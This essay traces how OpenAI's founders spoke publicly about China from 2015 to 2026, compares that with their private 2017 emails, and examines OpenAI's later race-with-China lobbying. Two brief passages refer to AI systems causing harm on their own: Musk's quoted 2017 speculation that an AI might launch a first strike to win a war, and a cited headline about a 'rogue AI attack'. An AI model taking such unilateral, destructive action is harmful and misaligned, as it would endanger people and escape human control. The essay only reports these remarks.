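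That same month, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed to the promise and to describe how it had prepared to carry it out. The group wanted OpenAI to include its response in its first annual public report on its mission, which the California agreement requires and which was due soon.

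## What the founders said about China in public, 2015 to 2023

Altman wrote about AI and other countries before OpenAI existed. In early 2015, a few months before he proposed the laboratory to Musk, he published two blog essays on what he called superhuman machine intelligence. *Machine intelligence, part 1* described it as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *Machine intelligence, part 2* discussed remedies. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates the second essay to the first week of March.

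He mainly proposed regulation by "the US government, and all other governments". He wanted a new American agency, checks on companies' progress, and a search for any group in the world that was training such a system. Ideally, the rules would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys", but he didn't say who was in either group.

The essay does not mention China, but Altman did briefly consider a race between countries. Some people worried that regulation would hold America back and let another country get there first. He thought a little regulation was unlikely to overcome American companies' "huge head start and density of talent". He did not dispute that it mattered which country came first, and his answer would no longer hold if the American lead shrank.

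Altman was writing for people in technology and said he wanted to begin a conversation. He did not yet have an AI laboratory to raise money for. When he later explained why OpenAI would spread AI widely, his example of a villain was "Dr. Evil", who tries to rule the world in the Austin Powers films. *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay reposted by the Future of Life Institute, quotes him.

### Brockman tells senators that America must lead

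Brockman mentioned China in testimony to a Senate subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness in late 2016, more than half a year before Musk sent him the article about the country's national plan. In his written *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he said that America had a lead in AI "but hardly a monopoly". He noted that Chinese teams had won the top categories of an image recognition contest that year, South Korea had announced a billion-dollar AI fund, and Canada was investing too.

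In this account, China was a fairly ordinary competitor. Brockman proposed competing on applications and cooperating on basic research. He thought that publishing research openly had helped the United States, because it drew scientists there and let Americans define the field's culture and values. His evidence included the Chinese search company Baidu, which had opened laboratories in the United States and begun to publish. He treated Baidu's presence in America as a sign of success when he spoke to the senators, but eight months later he agreed with Musk's private warning about China.

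He ended by arguing that the most powerful economy would eventually have to be the most AI-driven one, so the US "must lead the development and application of AI technologies". No founder wrote anything like this in the published private messages. His argument was about prosperity, and he said nothing in it about AGI, the military or dictatorship. It suited a subcommittee on competitiveness from which he wanted more money for basic research. Still, this public testimony is closer to OpenAI's later argument than the founders' emails are.

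### Musk in the summer of 2017

In mid-July 2017 Musk told American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilization and that they should regulate it before it was too late. He said market pressure meant companies had to pursue advanced AI or become irrelevant, so a regulator needed to make all of them pause, as Fortune (2017) reported on July 15. Six days later he sent Brockman and Sutskever the email about China.

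On August 20 Musk and 115 others signed a letter asking the United Nations for strict oversight of autonomous weapons. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was also a signatory, according to *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons* (Morris, 2017). Musk was therefore willing to act publicly with a founder of the laboratory he feared most, at least on weapons.

On September 4, 2017, Musk responded on Twitter to Russian President Vladimir Putin's recent claim that whichever country led in AI would rule the world. He wrote, "China, Russia, soon all countries w strong computer science", and predicted that national competition for AI superiority would be the most likely cause of a third world war. He added that one of the AIs might start the war if it calculated that striking first was the most likely way to win. Futurism's *AI Goes to War* (2017) reproduces the posts.

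Another user replied that governments were bad at AI and that a corporation would win, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Musk answered that governments don't have to follow normal laws and "will obtain AI developed by companies at gunpoint, if necessary".

This is very close to his private email of July 21, which also uses the verb "obtain". Musk made his worry public about six weeks after writing that email, but on Twitter he said governments in general would do the taking, rather than China. The government that could most easily send armed men to OpenAI would be the American one, because the company is on its soil.

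Musk presents China in these posts as a danger, along with Russia and eventually everyone else. He had just called the contest the most likely cause of a world war, so it would have been odd for him to ask America to win it, and he did not. He posted on a public holiday, asked nothing of his followers, and seems to have been thinking aloud.

### Brockman before the House, June 2018

Brockman had a good opportunity to warn about China when he testified to two House subcommittees on June 26, 2018, eleven weeks after OpenAI published its charter. Members had already raised the subject. Lamar Smith, who chaired the full committee, cited an estimate that China was investing $7 billion in AI through 2030 and quoted Putin's remark. Randy Weber, who chaired one of the subcommittees, said that Chinese and European investment already threatened American dominance. *Artificial Intelligence* (House Committee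 on Science, Space, and Technology, 2018), the hearing transcript, includes both statements.

Brockman's written statement, printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, does not name China. He warned that "a military arms race toward AGI" would pressure people to deploy a system before properly checking that it was safe. He wrote that a more adversarial climate would probably lead to a worse outcome. He asked Congress to lay the foundations for international coordination, and suggested measuring progress in AI as a modest first step. Each government that did so would need a team of specialists, and those teams would want to compare notes with their foreign counterparts.

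During questioning, Debbie Lesko asked which countries were the major players. Brockman said the United States was possibly at the top and that China and many European countries were "investing heavily", then turned to coordinating on safety and ethics. Weber asked for a yes or no on whether losing dominance in AI would put America in a really bad spot in worldwide competitiveness. Brockman and the other two witnesses said yes. A one-word answer to a leading question is weak evidence of Brockman's views, but he evidently thought American leadership mattered at least somewhat.

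Lesko then asked about espionage and hacking, and said her question was basically about China. Brockman replied that AI had grown out of a few academic laboratories that usually published their work, so researchers already shared most of the core work. He said companies were only starting to discuss what was too powerful to share, and for now each decided for itself. He did not mention anyone trying to obtain OpenAI's work.

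A member of Congress had asked him almost exactly the question that Musk's email was about, and he answered a different one. He may have had nothing to report, since OpenAI did not yet have many secrets. He also had a reason to avoid the subject. A minute earlier he had told Lesko that talent was the key to American leadership and that OpenAI employed people of many nationalities, and a congressional panic about Chinese spies could have made it harder to hire them.

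In one of its written follow-up questions, the committee asked whether government, industry or academic institutions should do the research towards AGI. Brockman replied that it would probably take the intellectual environment of universities, the resources of industry and the flexibility of a start-up. He did not list government, although less than a year earlier he had written "government project" as the third step of OpenAI's path. In his prepared statement, however, he hoped that companies "(and hopefully governments)" could come together "under one roof in some form" before anyone built so powerful a system. That may be what remained of the third step, or a clearer version of what he had meant all along.

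Brockman mainly asked the government to measure AI progress, using existing agencies. He did not ask for money for OpenAI or mention the Chinese AGI project that Altman had reportedly begun describing to intelligence officials. He could have hinted at it to members who were already worried about China, though an open hearing is a poor place for secret intelligence. His silence suggests that he had not heard the claim, did not believe it, or did not think it belonged in public.

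Sutskever spoke in public about these questions less than the others. The film-maker Tonje Hessen Schei interviewed him between 2016 and 2019 for the documentary *iHuman*, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. He said on camera that he worried teams racing to build AGI first would have less time to make sure it cared about people, and that it was important for several countries to build it together, without naming them. The idea resembles the consortium that OpenAI's managers reportedly discussed in 2017, before the plan turned into a bidding war.

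### 2023: an international authority and a speech to Beijing

ChatGPT made OpenAI famous at the end of 2022, and the company's leaders began to address governments directly. On May 22, 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, about systems far more capable than AGI. They proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new authority would inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could restrict what the project deployed.

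They also wanted the leading projects to coordinate. They suggested that the projects could agree to limit how fast capabilities grew each year, or that major governments "could set up a project that many current efforts become part of". The second idea repeats the "government project" of 2017, but with several governments involved and Altman's name on the proposal.

The three men did not name any country, but their plan needed China as a partner, because an inspection agency that could not enter Chinese data centers would leave out one of the few countries able to build such a system. The plan would also have suited OpenAI. It exempted existing systems, which were the ones OpenAI sold, and its cap on yearly growth would have tended to keep OpenAI ahead of its competitors.

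Altman was more explicit on June 10, when he spoke by video link to a conference in Beijing. Zheng, in *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*, quotes him as saying that China had some of the best AI talent in the world, and that making advanced AI do what people intend was so hard that it "requires the best minds from around the world". He told the audience that the stakes for global cooperation had "never been higher". The Star's *OpenAI’s CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines* (2023) reported that he also said OpenAI would open-source more of its models, without giving a date. Making that promise to a Beijing audience suggests that he was not preoccupied with China obtaining OpenAI's work.

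Altman's audience was worth winning over. CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* (2023) reports that Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, had given a keynote address. ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking* reports that Baidu, the telecoms company Huawei and Anthropic all sent speakers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the most respected AI researchers, also spoke, so Altman's appearance was not especially daring.

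Altman had said much the same in Seoul the day before the Beijing speech, which suggests the speech was more than politeness to his hosts. In Seoul he argued that AI's global impact "requires global cooperation", according to TechHQ's *OpenAI calls for collaboration with China on AI regulations*. He was promoting international cooperation that month, during a four-week tour of 25 cities that OpenAI's *Insights from global conversations* (2023) describes as a chance to meet users, developers and policymakers. In Beijing he added the praise for Chinese researchers and the invitation to help write the rules.

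### Musk on "Team Humanity"

Musk had visited China less than two weeks earlier. He met several ministers, had dinner with the head of the battery maker CATL, a key supplier to Tesla, and visited Tesla's factory in Shanghai. According to a Chinese ministry's press release, cited in MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk's quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023), he compared the US and Chinese economies to conjoined twins.

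On June 5 he described the trip to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then a Democratic presidential candidate, in a live audio conversation on Twitter. According to The National's *Elon Musk says China looking to initiate AI regulations* (2023), he said he had had "very productive discussions" with China's senior leaders about the risks of AI, and that the Chinese government would introduce regulation. China had already proposed rules for generative AI, which according to TechHQ included a ban on "politically sensitive" speech, but a government can want to control what chatbots say about it without wanting to slow AI development.

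Musk went further on July 12, the day he launched xAI, in a conversation with two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher. He said China was "on Team Humanity" and "definitely interested" in a cooperative international framework. Bloomberg's Edgerton reported that Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, used the label "Team Genocidal Communism" instead. Musk called himself "kind of pro-China" and admitted to "some vested interests" there, according to The Washington Times (2023).

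Musk's argument was better than the slogan because it didn't depend on the Communist Party caring about humanity. He had told Chinese leaders that a digital superintelligence could replace the party, and he thought this had resonated with them because no government "wants to find itself unseated" by one. NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China* also reports Gallagher's reply that Xi Jinping might take the warning seriously but press on anyway, and would use AI to cement "totalitarian control". Musk could answer only with his impression of meetings with officials who had good reasons to please a large foreign investor.

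In the same hour he predicted that if history were a television series, the season would end with "a showdown between the West and China" and the series with AGI. He still expected conflict with China, mainly over Taiwan, but thought that superintelligence would make it seem minor. In the reported parts of the conversation, he did not mention his old fear that China would take what American laboratories developed.

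### Public and private positions compared

| Public statement | China's role | Closest private counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's essays, 2015 | None | His May 2015 email, in which the rival is Google |
| Brockman to the Senate, 2016 | Economic and scientific rival | None |
| Musk on Twitter, September 2017 | Danger, along with Russia and others | His July 2017 email on China |
| Brockman to the House, 2018 | Unnamed in his statement; a heavy investor when asked | His January 2018 email against racing |
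| Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, May 2023 | Unnamed, but a necessary partner | "Government project", July 2017 |
| Altman to Beijing, June 2023 | Partner | None; reportedly told officials the opposite from 2017 |
| Musk on Twitter, June and July 2023 | Partner, with a conflict expected over Taiwan | His July 2017 email on China |

The founders' public and private statements agree most closely about an AI race. Brockman's warning to Congress in June 2018 made much the same point as his email to Musk that January. Many members of Congress wanted to stay ahead of China, so they were no more likely than Musk to welcome the warning. This is another reason to think Brockman believed it.

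The founders kept private their worry about theft by China in particular. Musk spoke publicly about all governments instead, and Brockman did not address the worry when Lesko asked. Altman's reported claim about a Chinese AGI project also appears in none of these statements. If he believed it, he was inviting the country behind that project to help write the safety rules.

By 2023, the founders' public position on China was clearly friendlier than anything in their private messages, where the only substantive remark about China is a suspicious one from Musk. In 2016, however, Brockman was more competitive about China in front of senators than any founder was in the emails.

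### Does 2023 break the continuity?

In 2023, Altman made a point of addressing a Beijing audience as colleagues, when he could easily have kept quiet. That year's statements fit poorly with the simplest explanation of OpenAI's later race rhetoric, which is that the founders feared China in 2017, kept quiet about it, and said so openly from 2024.

The problem is worst for Altman, who did the most to make the later argument. He was not on the July 2017 emails. His only statements on China in this record before 2024 are the Beijing speech and an early remark that named the Chinese government as one of several owners he would not want AGI to have. The case that he privately saw China as the enemy rests on what unnamed officials remember him saying when he was seeking money.

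The founders' views on China may not have changed, since people often cooperate with rivals. The United States negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union while building missiles to aim at it. As early as 2016, Brockman had recommended competing and cooperating at the same time, and nothing Altman said in Beijing committed OpenAI to letting China win. The founders could have favored both competing and cooperating with China without contradiction, though this doesn't show that they did.

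A defender of continuity might also say that the founders were being diplomatic in their speeches and sincere in their emails. That is plausible for Musk, who had a factory in Shanghai, but less so for Altman, since OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China. But hostile remarks need the same scrutiny as friendly ones, because they too may have been tailored to their audience. Brockman spoke about American leadership to a subcommittee on competitiveness, and Altman reportedly gave his warnings to people with a budget for countering China. Anyone who dismisses every friendly remark as tact but accepts every hostile one as sincere will find continuity whatever the founders said.

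A more promising defence starts from Altman's 2015 essay, in which he wasn't worried about another country developing advanced AI first because he thought American companies were far ahead. In mid-2023 OpenAI was ahead of everyone, and a leader risks little by cooperating. He may have wanted America in front throughout, and only begun to say so loudly when the lead looked less safe. This would be a real continuity, and if it existed, his tone should have followed China's progress. But it would go back to a public blog post and would not depend on the emails of July 2017.

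## The race rhetoric of 2024 compared with the private record

On July 25, 2024, Altman wrote in a Washington Post article, *Who will control the future of AI?*, that the United States and its allies had to keep authoritarian governments from taking the lead in AI. Thirteen months earlier, he had invited Chinese researchers to help make AI safe.

He wrote that either America and its allies would spread the benefits of AI around the world, or countries or movements "that don't share our values" would use it to strengthen their own power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He said America was ahead but might not stay there. He cited Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world, and China's aim of leading in AI by 2030, as evidence of what authoritarian governments wanted.

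Altman warned that if such governments took the lead, they could force American companies to hand over users' data and could build new cyberweapons. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024) lists his four remedies: better security, many more data centers and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions. The day before, Altman told Axios (2024) that the democratic world needed "to win here" and that politicians weren't taking this seriously enough.

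Both pieces of Altman's evidence were seven years old. The 2030 target comes from the plan that Musk had read about in July 2017, and Putin made his remark that September. Musk responded at the time by calling national competition over AI the most likely cause of a third world war, while Altman cited the remark as a reason to win that competition.

In 2023 Altman had proposed something like a third option, an international inspection agency that would have needed China's cooperation. In 2024 he still mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, but he wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition" to set the rules. His other model was ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, which the American government had set up in 1998.

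Neither of Altman's two futures resembles the outcome that worried Brockman most in January 2018, when he wrote that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. In Altman's account, a democratic victory would make safety easier to achieve. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that wanted Congress to require safe AI, replied the day Altman's article appeared. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), he agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but thought the article addressed far less than the whole problem.

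### 2017 and 2024 side by side

| | Emails of July 2017 | Article of July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Musk, with Brockman agreeing | Altman |
| Rival | "They", probably the Chinese government | Authoritarian governments, with Russia and China as examples |
| Feared event | China obtains OpenAI's work, most likely by theft | Authoritarian governments overtake America and use AI to control people; hackers steal models |
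| Remedy sought | A for-profit that also works on hardware, then a government project | Security, data centers and power plants, export rules, a US-led coalition |
| Audience | Two colleagues | Newspaper readers and policymakers, four months before an election |

The race argument of 2024 and the 2017 exchange came from different people. Altman, who did more than anyone to popularize the argument in 2024, is not named as a participant in the exchange.

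The remedies differ in who has to act. Musk and Brockman discussed what OpenAI should do about its own structure, and a government appears only in the undated third step. Almost everything Altman wanted in 2024 needed action from Washington or the states.

None of the founders' disclosed messages from 2015 to 2018 contrasts democracy with autocracy. The closest they come is the phrase "AGI dictatorship" in September 2017, where the possible dictators are Hassabis and Musk. Musk's email about China doesn't explain why it would be bad for China to have OpenAI's work, perhaps because he thought it was obvious. The fear of theft in Altman's argument has a precedent in the messages, but the moral half, that AI should belong to countries with elections and free markets, does not.

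### The espionage debate of 2024

The closest parallel to Musk's email came in March 2024, four months before Altman's article, when the investors Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen argued online about whether AI laboratories should keep their work secret. Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, had defended its decision to publish less. Andreessen replied that the laboratories were the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese". He said a modern version of the Rosenbergs, the American couple executed in 1953 for spying for the Soviet Union, could easily pass the laboratories' secrets to Beijing.

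*Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes Andreessen as writing, "The conclusion is obvious: OpenAI must be immediately nationalized." Andreessen favored open development and didn't want nationalization. He was trying to show that Khosla's view led there, because if AGI really is like the atomic bomb, it makes no sense to leave it with a badly guarded start-up. Brockman, by contrast, was serious when he moved from a worry about China to a "government project" in 2017.

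Musk joined in on March 3, writing that it "would certainly be easy for a state actor to steal their IP". In 2017 he had written about what "we" develop and stressed China's determination. In 2024 he wrote of "their" IP, named no country, and stressed how weak OpenAI's defenses were. He had sued OpenAI days earlier, so he had a reason to make it look careless. Even so, this post is the best evidence that any of the four carried the private worry of 2017 into the public debate of 2024.

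The worry about spying also made more sense by 2024. OpenAI had been giving away much of what a spy might have wanted in 2017, but it now kept its model weights secret. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the finished model without paying to train it. The first remedy Altman proposed in July 2024 was to stop hackers from stealing weights and training data.

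A known theft doesn't always mean that a government ordered it. A jury convicted Ding Linwei of economic espionage after he stole documents about Google's AI chips, but a judge in California later overturned that verdict, according to a notice on The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, which is harder than proving that he took the documents.

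In 2026 the main complaint was about distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers and needs no spies. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the White House had accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5, though lawyers told Fortune that the practice was a legal gray area. Musk's vague verb "obtain" covers this case better than "steal" would have.

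Brockman answered the complaint much more calmly than he had answered Musk. He told reporters in July 2026 that AI mattered for "national competitiveness" and that the public was right to care, but that stopping distillation was ultimately "a technical question". Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that his solution is to detect customers who seem to be collecting answers for training. OpenAI had nevertheless pressed the government to act and had written to Congress about distillation that February.

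### OpenAI's requests to Washington

Altman quickly adapted his argument to Donald Trump's election. On November 6, 2024, he congratulated Trump and wrote that it was "critically important" for America to keep its lead in AI "with democratic values". On December 1 he told Fox Business that the country needed the best AI infrastructure in the world and that he believed Trump would be "very good at that".

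Fortune's *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China* (Pringle, 2024) quotes Altman as saying that "the United States and our allies need to lead this", but none of the remarks it quotes mention China. In July he had told Axios that OpenAI would work with whoever won, so his praise of Trump is better explained by Trump's victory than by concern about China.

OpenAI's policy papers were blunter. Its Economic Blueprint of January 13, 2025 called AI "a race America can and must win" (OpenAI, 2025). It estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI projects, and warned that whatever America failed to attract would go to projects backed by China. According to Semafor, the full document also suggested that the government promise to buy computing capacity, since private markets might not pay for enough of it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told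 Fox News that the company had designed many of these policies to protect the American lead.

That March the White House was collecting ideas for a national AI plan. In OpenAI's reply, Lehane (2025) wrote of "American-led AI built on democratic principles" prevailing over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI", where CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party. He then used China to support most of OpenAI's requests:

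- Washington should shield AI companies from state laws. State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and Lehane argued that states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.
- Companies should be free to train AI on copyrighted work. If Chinese developers could use everything and Americans could not, the race would be "effectively over". OpenAI was defending itself against several copyright lawsuits at the time.
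- The government should help to pay for data centers through loans, tax credits and guaranteed purchases.
- Countries that wanted unrestricted access to American AI chips could have to ban Chinese equipment, and any Chinese models that created privacy and security risks, from their data centers.
- China and its closest partners should form a separate group, with no access to "democratic AI systems".

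Fortune (2025) noted the "frequent invocations of China" and summed up OpenAI's message as a warning that China would take the lead if the company didn't get its way. The copyright argument is too broad, because it would also justify dropping any American law that slows companies down and that China doesn't have.

In October, Lehane (2025) told the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while America had added 51, and called the difference an "electron gap". He wanted America to build 100 gigawatts a year, which would about double its pace, though China would still be building more than four times as much. He also asked for grants and loans for manufacturers and a tax credit expanded to cover AI data centers. OpenAI was then planning $500 billion of its own data centers.

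### Musk, Brockman and Sutskever since 2024

Musk now expects China to do very well without stealing anything. In January 2026 he predicted that China would "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power for AI because it could generate so much electricity, according to investingLive. Fortune (2026) reported that he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that month that China's growth in electricity was "tremendous". In July he told The Economist that China would very probably lead in AI at some point, and that banning its models in America would not prevent this, according to 每日经济新闻's *马斯克：未来某个时刻中国极有可能成为AI领导者 美国就算禁用中国模型也挡不住* (2026). 央视财经's *马斯克说中国有望成为AI领导者马斯克看好中国大模型* (2026) reports his reasoning that power and chips limit everyone and that China is well placed in both.

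On August 20 Musk called China the strongest competitor of SpaceXAI, the company he formed from SpaceX and xAI, according to IT之家's *全球首富马斯克：在 AI 领域，中国是迄今最强竞争对手* (2026). *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that less than four weeks later he called for American and Chinese laboratories to cooperate. So Musk, like Altman, now talks mainly about China overtaking America, but he doesn't conclude that America must win.

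He too has a commercial interest. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, he asked where anyone outside China would find enough electricity for new data centers. He proposed putting them in space, and his own rockets would launch them.

In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering a ban on advanced Chinese models, Brockman told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" and that safety mattered more than who had made a model. He did not disagree with the ban outright in these July 23 remarks, as Forlini noted, although people often describe him as opposing it. He had given about $25 million to a group supporting Trump that January, which may explain his caution.

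OpenAI went further than he did by signing Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counts 235 signatory companies, lists OpenAI among the later ones, and reads the letter as an attempt to prevent limits on such models.

OpenAI's public position had not been consistent. Days earlier Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, had argued that the government should create regulatory uncertainty around Chinese open models, then retracted the argument after criticism, according to Shopifreaks (2026). The same page cites an Axios report that American frontier laboratories had asked for the ban. Brockman said only that he had not personally discussed a ban with the administration.

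Sutskever has taken no prominent part in the race rhetoric. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which Forlini (2026) calls secretive in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. He also has no published reply in the July 2017 thread, so there is little to compare in either his public or private statements.

### Is the race real?

Some critics think American companies invented the race. The Wire China's article calls the idea that both countries are racing to AGI "powerful, yet misleading". In this view, American companies are pursuing superintelligence while China's strategy prioritizes long-term development. China's 2017 plan fits this view fairly well, since its reported goals were mostly about industry and practical uses. Altman cited the plan's 2030 target as though China had entered the same race as OpenAI.

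Others focused on what Altman stood to gain. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* noted that his argument wasn't new, though his proposals had become more detailed. It also saw an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

Dario Amodei makes the best case that the worry is justified. In 2017 he opposed selling AGI to competing governments, partly because it would feed an arms race. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, he wrote that his main concern was authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than America, and he called the Chinese Communist Party "clearly the most capable threat". He did not support banning open models. According to Forlini, he cared more about limiting chip exports, preventing distillation and testing every model for safety. He competes with Chinese laboratories, so he isn't neutral either, but he says he has held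 these views for many years.

The two sides disagree less about Musk's email than about Altman's article. A government may want what OpenAI develops without racing towards AGI, simply because the technology is useful and easy to steal. Musk's fear of theft can therefore be sound even if the race is mostly an American idea, but Altman's argument depends on the race being real, or at least likely. The article could also help bring about such a race, since Chinese officials who read that America intends to win have a reason to start racing.

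### Was it an old view revived?

If Altman was repeating a 2017 belief in 2024, the people who held it in 2017 should have been the ones repeating it, with much the same fears. The fear of theft did return in 2024, and Brockman had told senators in 2016 that America must lead in AI.

The founders who worried about China in private were mostly not the ones who used the race rhetoric of 2024. Musk was the most worried in 2017, and he now wants cooperation. Brockman agreed with him "100%" at the time, but now says the issue isn't really who creates a model. Altman was the main one making the race argument in 2024, a year after he praised Chinese researchers to a Beijing audience.

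Intelligence officials quoted by The New Yorker do connect Altman with the old view, recalling that from 2017 he was warning them about a Chinese AGI project. If they remember correctly, he revived his own earlier pitch for money in 2024, not the worry in Musk's email.

OpenAI has also had reasons to make the view look older than it is. In a court filing a month after Lehane's submission to the White House, the company's lawyers overstated how much China had mattered to the founders in 2017.

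### An argument for large sums of money

OpenAI's leaders may instead have brought up China whenever they needed a lot of money. If so, they would mention it when asking for funding and mention it less when they wanted something else. Their main appeals to governments, both public and reported, fit this pattern closely.

| Appeal | What they asked for | China presented as a rival? |
|---|---|---|
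| Brockman to senators, 2016 | More money for basic research | Yes |
| Altman to intelligence officials, from 2017 (reported) | Billions in government funding | Yes |
| Brockman to the House, 2018 | Measurement of progress, international coordination | Only when asked |
| Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023 | An international inspection agency | No |
| Altman in The Washington Post, 2024 | Data centers, power plants, security, export rules | Yes |
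| OpenAI to the White House, March 2025 | Relief from state laws, use of copyrighted work, public finance | Yes |
| OpenAI to the White House, October 2025 | Electricity, grants, loans, tax credits | Yes |

The private messages don't fit this explanation well. The founders often wrote to each other about money in 2017 and 2018, but China came up in only one exchange. So the explanation has to be narrower: they used China as an argument when they wanted something from the American government. Rivalry with China matters more to a government than to investors, who care about returns.

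Even the narrower version doesn't prove that anybody was insincere, because a person who truly fears China will ask the government to act and will probably mention China when asking. Cases where the argument went against OpenAI's interests would be better evidence. The proposed ban of 2026 comes close, because it would have removed some cheap competitors and a believer in the race could easily have defended it. OpenAI signed a letter opposing it. But Forlini thinks the company may have feared a government that decides which models firms can offer. That June, officials had effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. OpenAI had reasons of self-interest both to support the ban and to oppose it, so its choice doesn't settle whether its fear of China was sincere.

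### A change of mind after new events

Altman may have learned something between June 2023 and July 2024. If so, he would probably have mentioned it, but he cited a plan and a remark from 2017, both of which he could have known about when he addressed the Beijing conference. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because people naturally use familiar facts in a newspaper article for general readers.

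The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, six months after the article. The release came too late to explain why Altman started using race rhetoric, though it is the most obvious event to cite. It can explain why OpenAI's tone hardened that March, when Lehane wrote that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

DeepSeek seems to have changed what OpenAI did. The company had long resisted calls to make its technology fully open source, but in August 2025 Altman said that competition from Chinese models had been a factor in its decision to release open-weight models. Otherwise, Newsio (2025) quotes him as saying, the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open source models". Giving a model away is a bigger step than writing an article, so by then he probably was worried about Chinese competition. The release doesn't show whether he was also worried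 about authoritarian rule.

The new event could also have been progress in AI. Someone who comes to think that AGI is near has more reason to care who builds it, even if nothing has changed in China. Lehane wrote in March 2025 that America's AI industry was approaching AGI. The American lead that had reassured Altman in 2015 may also have looked less safe to him. This is plausible, but neither his article nor his interview with Axios describes such a change.

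### From laboratory to national industry

In July 2017 OpenAI had 55 employees and 600 GPUs, and it could do most of what it wanted without the government. By October 2025 it had more than 800 million weekly users, and its plans depended on permits, power lines, import and export rules, and skilled electricians. If this change produced the race rhetoric, the rhetoric should come from the company's policy staff as much as from its founders, its topics should change with the company's business, and other companies in the same position should use it too.

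Lehane, who was not a founder, signed OpenAI's submissions. He applied the same argument to copyright and state laws, and his role explains those requests more easily than fundraising does, since they would not have brought OpenAI any government money. Pringle wrote in 2024 that many technology executives were calling for America to stay ahead of China. OpenAI had also moved closer to the security agencies. Weeks before Altman's article, it announced that the retired general Paul Nakasone would join its board's safety and security committee. In March 2025 it asked for faster security clearances and offered to build models trained on classified data for the government. Of OpenAI's public proposals, this offer is the closest to one reading of Brockman's "government project", in which a private company works for the state under contract.

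The timing fits this explanation less neatly, because OpenAI was already a matter of national interest in mid-2023, when Altman spoke to the Beijing conference by video link. He wanted rules from governments then and construction a year later, and the second request may be the part of the new role that mattered.

Musk belongs to the national industry at least as much as Altman does, since SpaceX launches satellites for the American military and SpaceXAI competes directly with OpenAI. Yet he asks for cooperation with China, perhaps because his Shanghai factory gives him more to lose there than OpenAI has.
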